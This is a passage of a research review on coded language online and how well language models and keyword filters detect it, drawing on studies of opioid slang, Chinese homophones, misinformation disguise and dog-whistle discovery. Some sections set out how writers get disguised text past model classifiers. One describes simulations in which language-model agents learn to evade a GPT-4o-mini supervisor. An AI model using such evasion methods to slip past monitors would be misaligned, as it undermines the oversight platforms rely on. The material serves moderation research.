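Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective API in February 2026, ahead of the December shutdown. According to the closure notice, AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool. The notice offers users no help in moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers with those scores, but after December they won't be able to test Perspective on new words.

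## Whether large language models can recognize words they have never seen

A classifier trained on labeled posts has little information about a coded word that doesn't appear in them. A large language model might still recognize the word in one of three ways.

A model that recognizes a coded word may have learned it in training. People have often explained online that "accountant" can mean a sex worker, so a recent model can probably recall that meaning. Recognizing such a word is not evidence that the model can recognize words invented after it was trained.

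A large language model may recognize a word it has never seen by decoding it with a rule. ROT13, for example, is a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. A model that has learned to reverse it can read any familiar English word written that way, even if nobody has typed the encoded string before.

A large language model may infer from the rest of a post that a word it has never seen stands for something else. If someone writes "three weeks off florp and the withdrawal still keeps me up", most readers will take the made-up word "florp" for a drug. Inference often gives only the general subject. In this example, "florp" could be heroin or coffee.

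Published tests suggest that models are fairly good at decoding unfamiliar words when the prompt describes the technique used to disguise them, and at inferring their meaning when the rest of the post is informative. They do much worse when a post is short and its other words provide no clues.

Most scores combine the three abilities, so recall can make a model look better at the other two than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) measured this effect with *xiehouyu*, Chinese sayings in which the first half is a riddle and the second half is the answer. Leading Chinese models averaged 90.6% on existing but very rare sayings and 67.0% on newly written ones, a drop of 23.6 points. English-centric models dropped by less than 10 points, probably because they had memorized fewer of the rare sayings. The smaller drop doesn't mean they did better on the new ones. Although the sayings aren't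 coded words, the gap shows how much a test built from existing material can overstate performance on new material.

Recall can also fail. *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) found that models often missed harassment hidden in the slang of people born from 2010 to 2024. 404 Media reported that the study tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 and compared them with children, parents and professional moderators. Some of the slang may have been newer than the models' training data, but a model can also miss harassment in slang it has learned if it misjudges the tone.

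### Opioid slang replaced with Pokémon names

The most direct test of inference comes from public health. Researchers who track the overdose crisis through social media need to find posts about opioids, but slang terms such as "smack" usually mean something else. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori et al., 2026) tested whether models could still find such posts after the slang changed.

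The researchers chose eight ambiguous slang terms and collected 20 tweets for each, ten about opioids and ten in which the word had another meaning. They then replaced the slang term in all 160 tweets with the name of a Pokémon, a creature from the Nintendo games. The models could not have learned the drug meanings of these names in training, because the researchers had just invented those meanings. The names also appeared in the harmless tweets, so a model couldn't succeed by flagging every Pokémon name.

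The four models were GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The researchers prompted each model to reason step by step about whether a tweet referred directly to opioid use, then answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". They counted "unsure" as "no".

| Measure | Original tweets, range across models | Tweets with Pokémon names, average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.900–1.000 | 0.784 |
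| F1 | 0.889–1.000 | 0.712 |
| Precision | not stated | 0.981 |
| Recall | not stated | 0.587 |

With the Pokémon names, the average model caught about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and raised about one false alarm. Every model had a recall above 0.5 and a precision of at least 0.924. For the original tweets, the lowest accuracy and F1, if they belong to the same model, are consistent with catching 64 of the 80 and raising no false alarms. The average model therefore caught at least 17 fewer opioid tweets with the new words.

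Performance fell far more for a keyword filter based on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang. The filter had flagged nearly all the original tweets, including harmless ones. After the replacement, it caught 10% of the opioid tweets, and only because they contained other words on the list. About half of the tweets it flagged were still harmless.

A recall of 0.587 could be more useful than it sounds if many people use the same new word. If a model had an independent 58.7% chance of catching each post, it would miss five posts in a row only about 1% of the time:

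(1 − 0.587)⁵ = 0.012.

In practice, misses are not independent, because members of a community write similar posts. Still, Carpenter and colleagues point out that researchers could notice a new term from a few detected examples. They support this kind of monitoring for whole populations but strongly oppose using it to censor or profile people who may use opioids.

### Whether Pokémon names resemble new slang

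Carpenter and colleagues chose Pokémon names because many are blends or slight variations of existing words, and new slang often forms the same way. But a model has processed a great deal of text about the games, so it may take an altered tweet for a comment about them. The names also give no hint about opioids. A new coinage such as "unalive" has no competing meaning, and its parts hint at what it means. In these respects, recognizing the Pokémon names is harder than recognizing much real slang.

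In other respects the task is easier. The name of a cartoon creature stands out in a sentence about withdrawal, whereas people who want to hide a meaning can pick a word that fits the sentence, as "accountant" does. The original tweets also used ordinary drug slang, and their writers may not have tried to disguise the rest of the text, but someone avoiding a filter might leave out the word "withdrawal" too.

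The paper does not report how well people could classify the altered tweets. A person had judged the tweets when they still contained the real slang, and some may have had no other sign of opioids. If so, nobody could have identified those tweets after the change, and the best possible recall was below 1. Some of the misses may also have been "unsure" answers, which a moderation team could send to a person for review.

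The precision of 0.981 is less informative than the recall, because half the tweets were about opioids. In a second test, the researchers used real slang in its natural proportions. Of 5,895 tweets containing "smack", only 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 caught 25 of them with 5 false alarms (a precision of 0.83), while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 27 with 45 false alarms (0.38). Both did far better than a keyword filter, which would have flagged all 5,895. With new slang in natural proportions, precision would probably also fall below 0.981, but 80 harmless tweets are too few to estimate by how much.

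A third test, which didn't start from any particular term, used 4,062 labeled tweets. The models caught between 69% and 97% of those about opioids, while six word lists caught between 5% and 39%. The models' measured recall is probably too high, because the researchers checked every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged or was unsure about, but only 1,500 of those it had labeled harmless. More than 260,000 tweets remained unchecked, and any opioid tweets among them don't count as misses.

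In one case in this test, recall helped the models more than the human labeler. All four flagged a tweet that the labeler had marked as harmless, and the researchers then found that the tweet named a drug company that used to make a codeine cough syrup.

### Describing the mechanisms to a model

A model infers the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the rest of the post, but it may decode the word better if the prompt explains what to look for. Firoozfar and colleagues tested this on their 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They had three models from the first half of 2026 decide whether each post contained coded language. The prompts gave the same four worked examples, with or without a description of the study's eleven classes of disguise.

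| Model | Accuracy without description | Accuracy with description | Coded posts caught without | Coded posts caught with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 60.3% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 66.9% | 73.4% |

All three models caught more coded posts when given the description. Precision fell slightly for GPT-5.4 and by about four points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but rose slightly for DeepSeek V4. Accuracy improved much more for GPT-5.4 than for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had done better than GPT-5.4 without it.

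The description had to cover the right techniques. When the researchers tried four older classification schemes in its place, two lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy to about 77%, below its score with no description. A scheme that omits ciphers, for example, might lead a model to overlook them.

Bluesky supplied only 30% of the posts but about two thirds of GPT-5.4's additional correct answers. The model's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 88.0% on Bluesky and from 79.9% to 82.7% on TikTok. The other two models gained much less on Bluesky, so an operator could not count on a similar improvement with a different model or platform.

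The benefit also depended on the technique:

| Technique | Posts | Caught by GPT-5.4 without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and other formal encodings | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |
| Altered letters | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Similar sounds | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Initials and shortened words | 240 | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| New meanings for existing words or numbers | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |

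The gain was largest for formal encodings, where GPT-5.4 caught 60 of the 63 posts, up from 37. This would make sense if the model could already reverse many of the encodings but had not been checking for them. Reassigned words remained the hardest of the eleven classes. A prompt can explain that an ordinary word may have a hidden meaning, but it can't tell the model what that meaning is.

These figures overstate how well GPT-5.4 decoded individual words, because a post counts as caught if the model says it contains coded language, even if a different word in the post gave it away. When asked for the exact coded expressions, GPT-5.4 marked only 45% of the formal encodings with the description and 27% without it. Of the 257 expressions that combined techniques, it found 147 (57%) with the description and 101 (39%) without it.

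The results for each technique are somewhat circular, because the researchers sorted the coded expressions using the same scheme that they put in the prompt. They warn that this may favor their scheme. This is less of a problem for the overall results, because the annotators decided whether a post was coded before they assigned it to a class.

### Why the test is not purely about new words

Firoozfar and colleagues collected part of their sample by searching for terms from earlier studies and a pilot scan, so that they would find enough coded language. The rest were random posts on any topic. The posts dated from October 2025 to May 2026, but many of the coded words in them were older. A model could have learned those words in training, so the 84.3% combines recall with decoding and inference.

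Comparing the language models with older methods is also difficult, because the researchers tested the trained classifiers on keywords missing from their training posts but couldn't do the same for the language models. The two trained classifiers scored 68.1% and 68.4%, while labeling every post as uncoded would have scored 55.2%. Two methods that compared words by their embeddings and needed no labeled posts scored about the same as that baseline, at 51.5% and 58.6%. The language models were clearly better overall, but some of the 16-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the better classifier may come from GPT-5.4 having already learned more of the words.

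A cleaner test would use only words that people invented after a model's training data ended. It would need a reliable date for each word's first use and would have to be repeated for every new model. The Pokémon test avoids the problem by assigning meanings that nobody had used, but it is artificial.

### Weak results on Chinese reviews

Firoozfar and colleagues repeated their test on 800 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews, of which 392 contained coded language. They didn't adapt the description to Chinese.

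| Model | Accuracy without description | Accuracy with description | Coded reviews caught without | Coded reviews caught with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 70.0% | 17.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.9% | 80.7% | 53.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 54.9% | 62.9% | 11.5% | 25.5% |

The description helped all three models more than it had in English. Even so, GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the coded reviews and DeepSeek V4 missed about three quarters.

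At least some of this weakness probably comes from the prompt, which instructed the models to flag a word only if its hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation. The people who labeled the Chinese reviews used a broader definition that included harmless wordplay. The most common expression they labeled as coded, which appeared 102 times, was a character meaning "drip" that writers substituted for a similar-sounding grammatical word to seem cute. A model that followed the prompt would not have flagged it, and the researchers would have counted that as a miss.

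Older models did better on reviews from the same collection when the prompt matched the labels. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, the study that compiled the reviews, gave models its own definition of coded language and some examples:

| Model | Coded reviews caught | Share of flagged reviews that were coded | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% | 0.77 |
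| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% | 0.74 |

GPT-5-mini, a smaller 2025 model, caught 80% of the coded reviews, while GPT-5.4 caught 42% even when given the description. The samples weren't identical, but it is hard to explain such a large difference by assuming that GPT-5.4 is worse at Chinese.

But these higher scores are weak evidence that models can recognize new words. The researchers found many of the reviews by searching for coded expressions they already knew. Of the 184 different expressions in the data, 111 appeared only once. If each of these was the only coded expression in its review, a model could miss all 111 and still catch 88% of the 900 coded reviews.

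The same study included an experiment that helps separate inference from the other two abilities. Models predicted each reviewer's star rating from three versions of the coded review. One kept the coded words, one replaced them with a blank marker, and one replaced them with their plain meanings. If the coded version gave no better predictions than the blank one, the model was using only the rest of the review.

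| Model | Error with coded words | Error with blanks | Error with plain meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |

The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better. GPT-5-mini predicted ratings about as well with blanks as with the coded words, which suggests that the coded words told it little. DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well with the coded words as with their plain meanings, and much worse with blanks. It evidently understood much of what the coded words meant, though the experiment can't show whether it remembered their meanings or worked them out. GPT-5-mini still had the lower error on coded reviews, so a model can make up for poor decoding by inferring the rating from the rest of the review, at least when the rest makes the writer's opinion clear.

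### Decoding by sound

Sound is a good test of decoding in Chinese, because many characters share a pronunciation and their written forms often don't reveal it. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) replaced the characters in common four-character idioms with others that sounded the same, then asked models to recover the originals. The altered idioms were nonsense as written and very unlikely to have appeared in any training text.

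| Model | Idioms recovered |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 97.7% |

Three native speakers got nearly all of their smaller sample right. The models without reasoning did badly even though most of them had the necessary knowledge. GPT-4o could write the pronunciation of the altered characters 99.6% of the time, and could name an idiom from its pronunciation 94.6% of the time. Doing the two steps in sequence should succeed in about

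0.996 × 0.946 = 94% of cases,

but GPT-4o recovered only 61.8% when it had to go straight from the altered characters to the idiom. Reasoning gives a model room to write out the pronunciation first. Yue and colleagues found this intermediate step in the reasoning of the models that used it.

The second part of the test used sentences containing a pun. GPT-4o found the odd word in 97.6% of them but recovered the intended word in only 71.2%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 99.0% and 81.3%. Both models were therefore better at detecting the odd word than at working out what it stood for. Detection is enough for some filters, because they can send the post to a human moderator. But people also make puns for fun, and a filter that can't recover the meaning can't distinguish these jokes from insults.

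In both parts of the test, the models were told that there was something to decode. The hidden idioms were also common, so the models only had to connect a new form to a phrase they had already learned.

A program can also supply the steps for recognizing a disguised word. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a list of toxic words and a map of characters that sound alike to find possible disguised insults in Chinese text. A language model then uses the whole sentence to judge which of these are insults. The list has to include the insult but not its disguises, so the system would handle a new respelling of a listed insult but miss a new insult.

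Smaller models can learn to decode disguised text from examples. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, a multilingual classifier trained on ordinary Korean text had an F1 of 0.951 on ordinary posts and 0.537 on disguised ones. Half the posts were toxic, so the second score is little better than guessing. After training on disguised posts, the classifier reached 0.896 on disguised posts and improved slightly on ordinary ones. Some of the small models in the study matched or beat GPT-4.1, a much larger 2025 model that had received only five examples.

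But the same rules generated the disguises in both the training and test posts. The classifier learned to recognize new strings made with familiar techniques, and the result does not show whether it could handle a technique absent from its training.

### Short posts with no other clue

Outside a test, a filter has no labels showing which posts contain a hidden meaning. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) came closer to these conditions by having models classify 500 comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, as offensive or not. Every comment contained a sound-based substitution made by the person who wrote it, but only half were offensive. The others were jokes or typing errors.

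| Model and prompt | Offensive comments caught, out of 250 | False alarms, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 93 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, with pronunciations added | 125 | 9 |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 136 | 19 |

o3-mini, released in early 2025, had the best F1 score, 0.672. As in the Pokémon test, the models rarely flagged harmless posts but missed many harmful ones.

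Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step made it worse at detecting offensive words disguised by sound, although reasoning had helped with the altered idioms. For example, one comment reads "This building is sheltered from the wind", but in Chinese it sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy." In its reasoning, GPT-4o described the comment as an ordinary statement about a building and concluded that it contained no disguised offensive words. The altered idioms were nonsense as written, which is a sign that something is hidden, but this comment has a plausible literal reading, so the model had no reason to prefer another.

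Substitutions that looked odd on the page were easier to catch. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, had an F1 of 0.891 when writers replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, but 0.574 when they used other Chinese characters. Latin letters in a Chinese sentence stand out even if the model can't decode them. More thoroughly disguised words are also harder for people to read, which Fillies and colleagues treat as a limit on how far algospeak can go.

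Adding a pronunciation guide to every comment raised the number of offensive comments that GPT-4o caught from 109 to 125, with three more false alarms. The guide helped because it gave the model the sound of each comment, whether or not anything looked suspicious. Operators can automate this step, but GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments. Many Chinese syllables have several possible meanings, so the sound alone doesn't show which one the writer intended.

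Newer models would probably do better on this test. GPT-4o and o3-mini were both well behind the best models of 2026, and Yue and colleagues found that decoding by sound improved with model size and with reasoning. A model that checked the sound of every sentence might well catch the insult about the building. The most recent models in these studies are the three that Firoozfar and colleagues tested by June 2026, so no comparable scores exist for models released since then.

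A more capable model helps less when the post doesn't contain the information needed to settle its meaning. The model can detect that "This building is sheltered from the wind" has a second reading, but someone might really be describing a building. To tell which is meant, as with "long day, accountant life", it would need the conversation, the account's earlier posts, or the picture that came with the comment.

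None of these tests measured how much such context would help, since the models judged isolated pieces of text. Guo and colleagues also removed comments that were unclear without their context, so the 114 offensive comments that o3-mini missed were ones that human annotators could interpret from the text alone. A platform also has to deal with the unclear comments that the study excluded.

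## How the need to be understood limits evasion

Guo and colleagues left out comments that were unclear without their context. If human annotators couldn't tell what a comment meant, some of its intended readers probably couldn't either. A disguise that defeats the audience as well as the filter has failed, so a writer who wants to reach people has limited room for disguise. This argument has four premises:

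- The writer wants many people to understand the message.
- Changes that hide the meaning from a filter also hide it from people.
- The filter and the audience share much the same knowledge. If readers have information that the filter lacks, such as how a word sounds, a writer can use it to reach them and still get past the filter.
- The writer can't teach readers the code without exposing it to the filter.

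The first premise fits a propagandist on a large platform better than it fits a dealer whose 200 customers already know the code. Fillies and colleagues assume the first premise and test the second.

### Measuring the trade-off

Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing a common false claim about COVID-19, and checked that GPT-4o classified them as misinformation. GPT-4o then picked the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its classification. A researcher replaced these words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until about half the sentence had changed.

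This produced five levels of disguise. The researcher repeated the process with seven techniques: respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as another word, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases, similar sounds, and ordinary words given a new meaning (the paper's "code words"). The result was 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 items.

Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, did two tasks with these items. In the detection task, they judged whether a statement contained misinformation. In the understanding task, they tried to restore the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was more than 95% similar to the original.

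Fillies and colleagues expected understanding to follow a logistic curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the level of disguise, roughly the number of replaced words, and U(d) is the share of readers who understand the message. α sets how steeply understanding falls as d increases, and β is the level of disguise at which half the readers still understand. Detection, D(d), has a curve of the same shape with its own α and β.

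The paper uses the term "Majority Understandable Modulation" for the point where most of the audience can no longer follow the message. It doesn't use the term consistently, though. In its chart for reassigned words, the term refers to the point where most models stop detecting the misinformation.

For GPT-4o-mini and reassigned words, the detection curve had α = 1.48 and β = 2.71, while the understanding curve had α = 5.53 and β = 0.85. Half the statements therefore escaped detection after about 2.7 reassigned words, but the model failed to recover most of the original words after only about 0.85. The chance that a statement escapes the filter and a given reader understands it is

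U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

With one reassigned word, this comes to 0.30 × (1 − 0.93) = 0.02. The fitted curves give these values for the first few levels:

| Reassigned words | Flagged | Original words recovered | Escapes and is understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% | 2% |
| 1 | 93% | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 39% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The curve slightly underestimates recovery at one reassigned word, where GPT-4o-mini recovered 40% of the originals, but using that 40% would raise the chance of success only to about 3%. An appendix to the paper gives the detection threshold as 3.70 instead of 2.71. The lower figure fits better with another reported result, that 80% of the statements escaped detection at four reassigned words.

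With every other technique, it took more changes to get past GPT-4o-mini, but most left the writer no more room:

| Technique | Half the statements escape detection | Half the words can't be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigned words | 2.71 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.78 | 1.46 |
| Respelling as another word | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| Abbreviations | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Paraphrases | 4.43 | 0.76 |
| Similar sounds | above 5 | above 5 |
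| Respelling as a non-word | above 5 | above 5 |

To evade the model, a writer needs it to stop flagging the text before readers stop understanding it. Within the five levels tested, this happened only when words were respelled as other words. The model's threshold was 4.18 words and the readers' was 4.59, so no whole number of words lies between them. Text altered with similar sounds or non-words stayed readable, but the model also kept flagging it.

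All seven models lost the meaning of reassigned words before they stopped flagging the statements. Across all techniques, as the disguise increased, detection fell reliably in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and technique, and understanding fell reliably in 33. Each curve was fitted to only six points, so the thresholds are approximate.

### Flagging a message without decoding it

One of the 20 sentences is the claim that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen and kills the wearer. If the writer replaces "brain" with "kettle", the remaining words about masks, oxygen and death are enough for a model to recognize a familiar false claim. Restoring the missing word means choosing between "brain", "body", "blood" and several others, all of which would make the claim equally false.

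The scoring widens the gap between 0.85 and 2.71 because detection requires only a yes or no, while recovery requires nearly the exact word. An answer of "body" would count as wrong, although a person who read the sentence that way would have understood the message.

A model can also flag a statement because it looks odd. All 700 items contained misinformation, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that labeled every strange remark about masks as misinformation would have scored well. A fair test would also apply the same substitutions to true statements.

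Fillies and colleagues also conclude that models can detect misinformation without understanding it, and cite emoji as an example. GPT-4o-mini's thresholds for emoji, 3.78 for detection and 1.46 for recovery, support this better than the evidence they give. They point out that the detection results were statistically significant for six of the seven models and the understanding results for four. Those are counts of the models whose performance fell reliably as the disguise increased, and they don't measure how often the models succeeded.

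### Models in place of readers

The experiment had no human readers. The same seven models served as both filter and audience, so the two had exactly the same knowledge. The experiment therefore assumes the third premise instead of testing it. It can show how much disguise a model can handle in each role, but not whether a TikTok creator's followers would understand a word that the model couldn't recover.

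The researchers also made the substitutions themselves, so no reader had had a chance to learn them. "Unalive" would have failed the same test the first time someone used it if the rest of the sentence had given no clue to its meaning. Detection was also harder than usual because the words replaced first were those GPT-4o had identified as mattering most to its verdict, whereas the TikTok creators interviewed in 2022 had to guess which words mattered most.

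The sentences were all in English and all about COVID-19. People have repeated and debunked these claims so often that a model may recognize one from two or three remaining words. It would have less prior information about a new rumor or a threat against a private person, so the detection threshold could be much lower.

### Homophones on Weibo

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) describes an experiment on Weibo that did use human readers. In 608 posts that Weibo had censored, a program replaced the keywords that had probably triggered the censorship with homophones, which are written differently but sound the same or nearly the same. For each replacement, it chose at random from the 20 homophones with the most common characters.

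The researchers then posted both versions of every post from 12 new accounts. They checked once a minute, for 48 hours, whether each post was still visible:

| Outcome | Original posts | Posts with homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Lost when Weibo blocked or froze the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

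The homophones made little difference to how many posts survived, but mainly delayed removal. Among posts removed individually, those with homophones lasted an average of 3.94 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for the originals. This comparison excludes 195 of the 226 original posts that disappeared, because Weibo removed them by shutting down the account, so the threefold difference rests on 31 original posts.

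The third premise predicts these results. A keyword filter has no information about pronunciation, so it misses a homophone that a Chinese reader can recognize. Weibo also employed many human censors, who could read the disguised posts as well as the audience could and probably removed many of them later.

More than half of even the undisguised posts survived, probably because the accounts had no followers and many of the topics were old. The survival rates may not apply to popular accounts or current news.

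To test comprehension, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues hired 22 native Chinese speakers online and had three of them read each disguised post. Readers reported difficulty in 52 of 1,824 readings, and for 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three readers understood the post. Yet they recovered every original keyword in only 29.55% of readings, and at least half the keywords in 59.81%.

Readers in Fillies and colleagues' experiment usually failed to restore all the replaced words, so by that strict standard the posts would be well past the threshold. But the same readers said nearly all the posts were clear. Their reports are closer to what a writer cares about, though they probably overstate how well the posts would be understood online. The instructions told readers that some words had been replaced with homophones, and each person read about 83 posts on average, which gave them practice.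 Someone scrolling past a single post would have neither advantage. The experiment also recorded only whether readers reported difficulty, not whether they had understood the posts correctly.

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that an average homophone would match about 47,000 harmless posts a day. If Weibo blocked one such homophone for each of 422 censored keywords, and no post matched more than one, it would hide

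422 × 47,000 ≈ 20 million posts a day,

or about a fifth of all posts on the site. The alternative was to have people check the matches. A censor who read 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to get through one day's matches for a single keyword.

That estimate assumes the filter only matches strings and leaves everything else to people. A language model could use the rest of the post to rule out many harmless matches, although GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive homophones in Guo and colleagues' test.

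### Teaching the audience

A community can also teach its members reassigned words, which lets them understand more heavily disguised statements. In the logistic formula, β increases for members but stays the same for strangers. Suppose members have learned enough reassigned words to raise β from 0.85 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's detection curve doesn't change. At three reassigned words, nearly all members would understand, and about 61% of the statements would escape detection. The chance that a statement escapes and a member understands it would be about 60%, compared with almost zero for a stranger.

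People can hide their true message from one audience while getting it across to another. In *Mixed Messages*, Fleming and Darley (1991) had teenagers do this in some of the videotapes they recorded about the locations of secret meetings and about which of two objects they preferred. The viewers were the other senders, their friends, their parents and adult strangers. The intended audiences understood the hidden messages and the others missed them, because the senders used hand signals and teenage slang.

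Mehta and Giunchiglia found a similar gap between young people and AI models. They asked 24 users aged 11 to 14 about 100 slang expressions, and put the same expressions to parents, professional moderators and four language models:

| Group | Basic meaning | Harmful uses recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 92% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 35% |
| Language models | 58–68% | 33–42% |

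The answer key used interpretations that young users had validated, so the test favored those users. Even so, the gap was large, and it was wider for harmful uses than for basic meanings. A message can therefore be clear to its audience but hard for software and moderators to interpret. Newer models have probably learned many of these expressions.

People can learn a vocabulary without having it explained to them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) studied how people in conversation settle on shorter ways to refer to things as they build up shared knowledge. Speakers kept using the short forms with someone who had been a silent participant in the earlier conversation. A new member of a forum could learn its vocabulary the same way, by reading along.

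But when people explain a code in public comments, as some did under the *Daily Mail* video, moderators can read the explanation too, and it can become training data. Repeated use also leaves evidence of what a code means. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) describes algorithms that start from a list of plain terms, such as the formal names of drugs, then search text for substitutes and match each one to its plain term, for example "pot" to "marijuana". The algorithms don't need hand-labeled examples.

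Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of coded names invented by people with names generated by a program. The names people invented were more fitting and entertaining, but an automatic decoder found them more easily. This may be another case of the trade-off, if the connection that helps readers remember a name also helps a decoder find it.

The random homophones on Weibo were each too rare to attract attention. They were also too rare for readers to learn as fixed words, so readers had to recognize them by sound. A filter that converts text to pronunciation can do the same, however often the spelling changes.

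Public explanations of a code help a filter only if its operator has access to them and acts on them. A group that teaches its code in private messages or in person exposes much less, although any new member could still leak it. The community also has an advantage while operators find the explanation and update the filter.

The need to be understood limits evasion most when a writer wants to reach strangers on a public platform. Members of a small, stable group can use more obscure language because they already share the code, but fewer outsiders will understand them.

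### Simulated evasion

Simulations could show how the trade-off between evading filters and being understood develops over time, since researchers can run them repeatedly. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) had language models play users who tried to exchange forbidden information while another model supervised them. The scenarios were a number-guessing game, an illegal pet sale and a discussion of nuclear wastewater.

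In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025), Cai, Zhang and colleagues extended the design and ran two scenarios. In one, each of two models had to convey a four-digit password without mentioning numbers. In the other, a buyer and a seller arranged a pet sale. The supervisor, always GPT-4o-mini, applied a keyword filter and then judged the conversation. If it detected a violation, it ended the round and told the users why. Between rounds, the users revised two sets of written strategies, one for avoiding detection and one for making themselves clear. The program favored strategies that had worked before but sometimes tried ones it had used less.

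The researchers ran 15 trials per condition, each lasting 50 rounds. Over the rounds, conversations generally lasted longer before the supervisor stopped them, and the users conveyed more of the information correctly. At first sight this contradicts the trade-off, because evasion and understanding improved together.

The scoring explains at least part of this. The accuracy of a round was

accuracy = C × (A₁ + A₂) / 2,

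where A₁ and A₂ are the shares of the information that the two users inferred correctly. C was 1 if they completed all five turns and 0 if the supervisor interrupted them. If the users simply got better at avoiding interruptions, average accuracy would rise even if they understood each other no better than before. A fairer measure would be accuracy in completed rounds only, which Cai and colleagues don't report.

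The supervisor also had the same instructions in round 50 as in round 1, while the users received an explanation every time it caught them. Real platforms rarely explain their decisions in such detail, and they update their filters. The simulation can show that language models adapt to a fixed filter, but not that they would outpace one that also adapts.

Forty people rated a sample of GPT-4o's conversations. Their average scores were at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how well the raters grasped the implied meaning. But the raters saw only successful conversations, knew that the platform was moderated, and didn't have to work out the password or the details of the sale. The ratings therefore don't show how well an outsider would have understood the hidden information.

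Both users worked toward the same goal in a private conversation, so neither had to win over an audience or teach a newcomer. They mostly used analogies and indirect descriptions, and rarely invented code words. Cai and colleagues think this is partly because developers train commercial models to write in a conventional style. The researchers did no significance tests, and performance fluctuated from round to round. To test the trade-off between evading filters and being understood, a simulation would need a supervisor that learns from public conversations, and readers who join partway through.

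## Updating filters and the false alarms that follow

Unlike the supervisor in those simulations, a platform can change its filter when people change their words. A full update has five steps:

1. Notice a word that may have a hidden meaning.
2. Confirm the meaning and find out how often people use the word that way.
3. Change the filter.
4. Check how many acceptable posts the change affects.
5. Remove the entry once people drop the word or start using it harmlessly.

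Most published measurements concern finding words and changing filters.

### Finding candidate words

An early automated method for finding coded words uses word embeddings computed from a community's own posts. A moderator supplies some known coded words, called seeds, and a program lists each seed's neighbors, the words with the most similar embeddings. It can then list the neighbors of those neighbors. With ten neighbors per word, one seed produces up to 10 candidates in the first round and 100 more in the second, so the list soon fills with unrelated words.

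Later methods hide the seed word in real sentences and have a language model fill the gap. The simplest version can suggest only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, which rules out most phrases and many new spellings. Other methods also consider who uses a word and when. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist vocabulary, describes one that builds word lists from social and temporal patterns in conversations.

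Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) compared such methods in *Making FETCH! Happen*. In their test, FETCH!, a program receives a collection of posts and about a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and has to find the rest. They also built a system, EarShot, which computes an embedding for every post and finds the posts closest to those that contain the dog whistles it was given. One version then has a language model list the dog whistles in these posts. Another keeps only the posts that a classifier or language model flags as suspicious, and extracts their keywords.

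They scored the methods with F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision, to limit the work for human reviewers:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Collection | Posts | Presence of dog whistles | Best earlier method | EarShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 16,000 | In every post, according to GPT-4 | 5.9% | 23.3% |
| Gab, a far-right platform | About 300,000 | More common than on most platforms | 1.9% | 5.7% |
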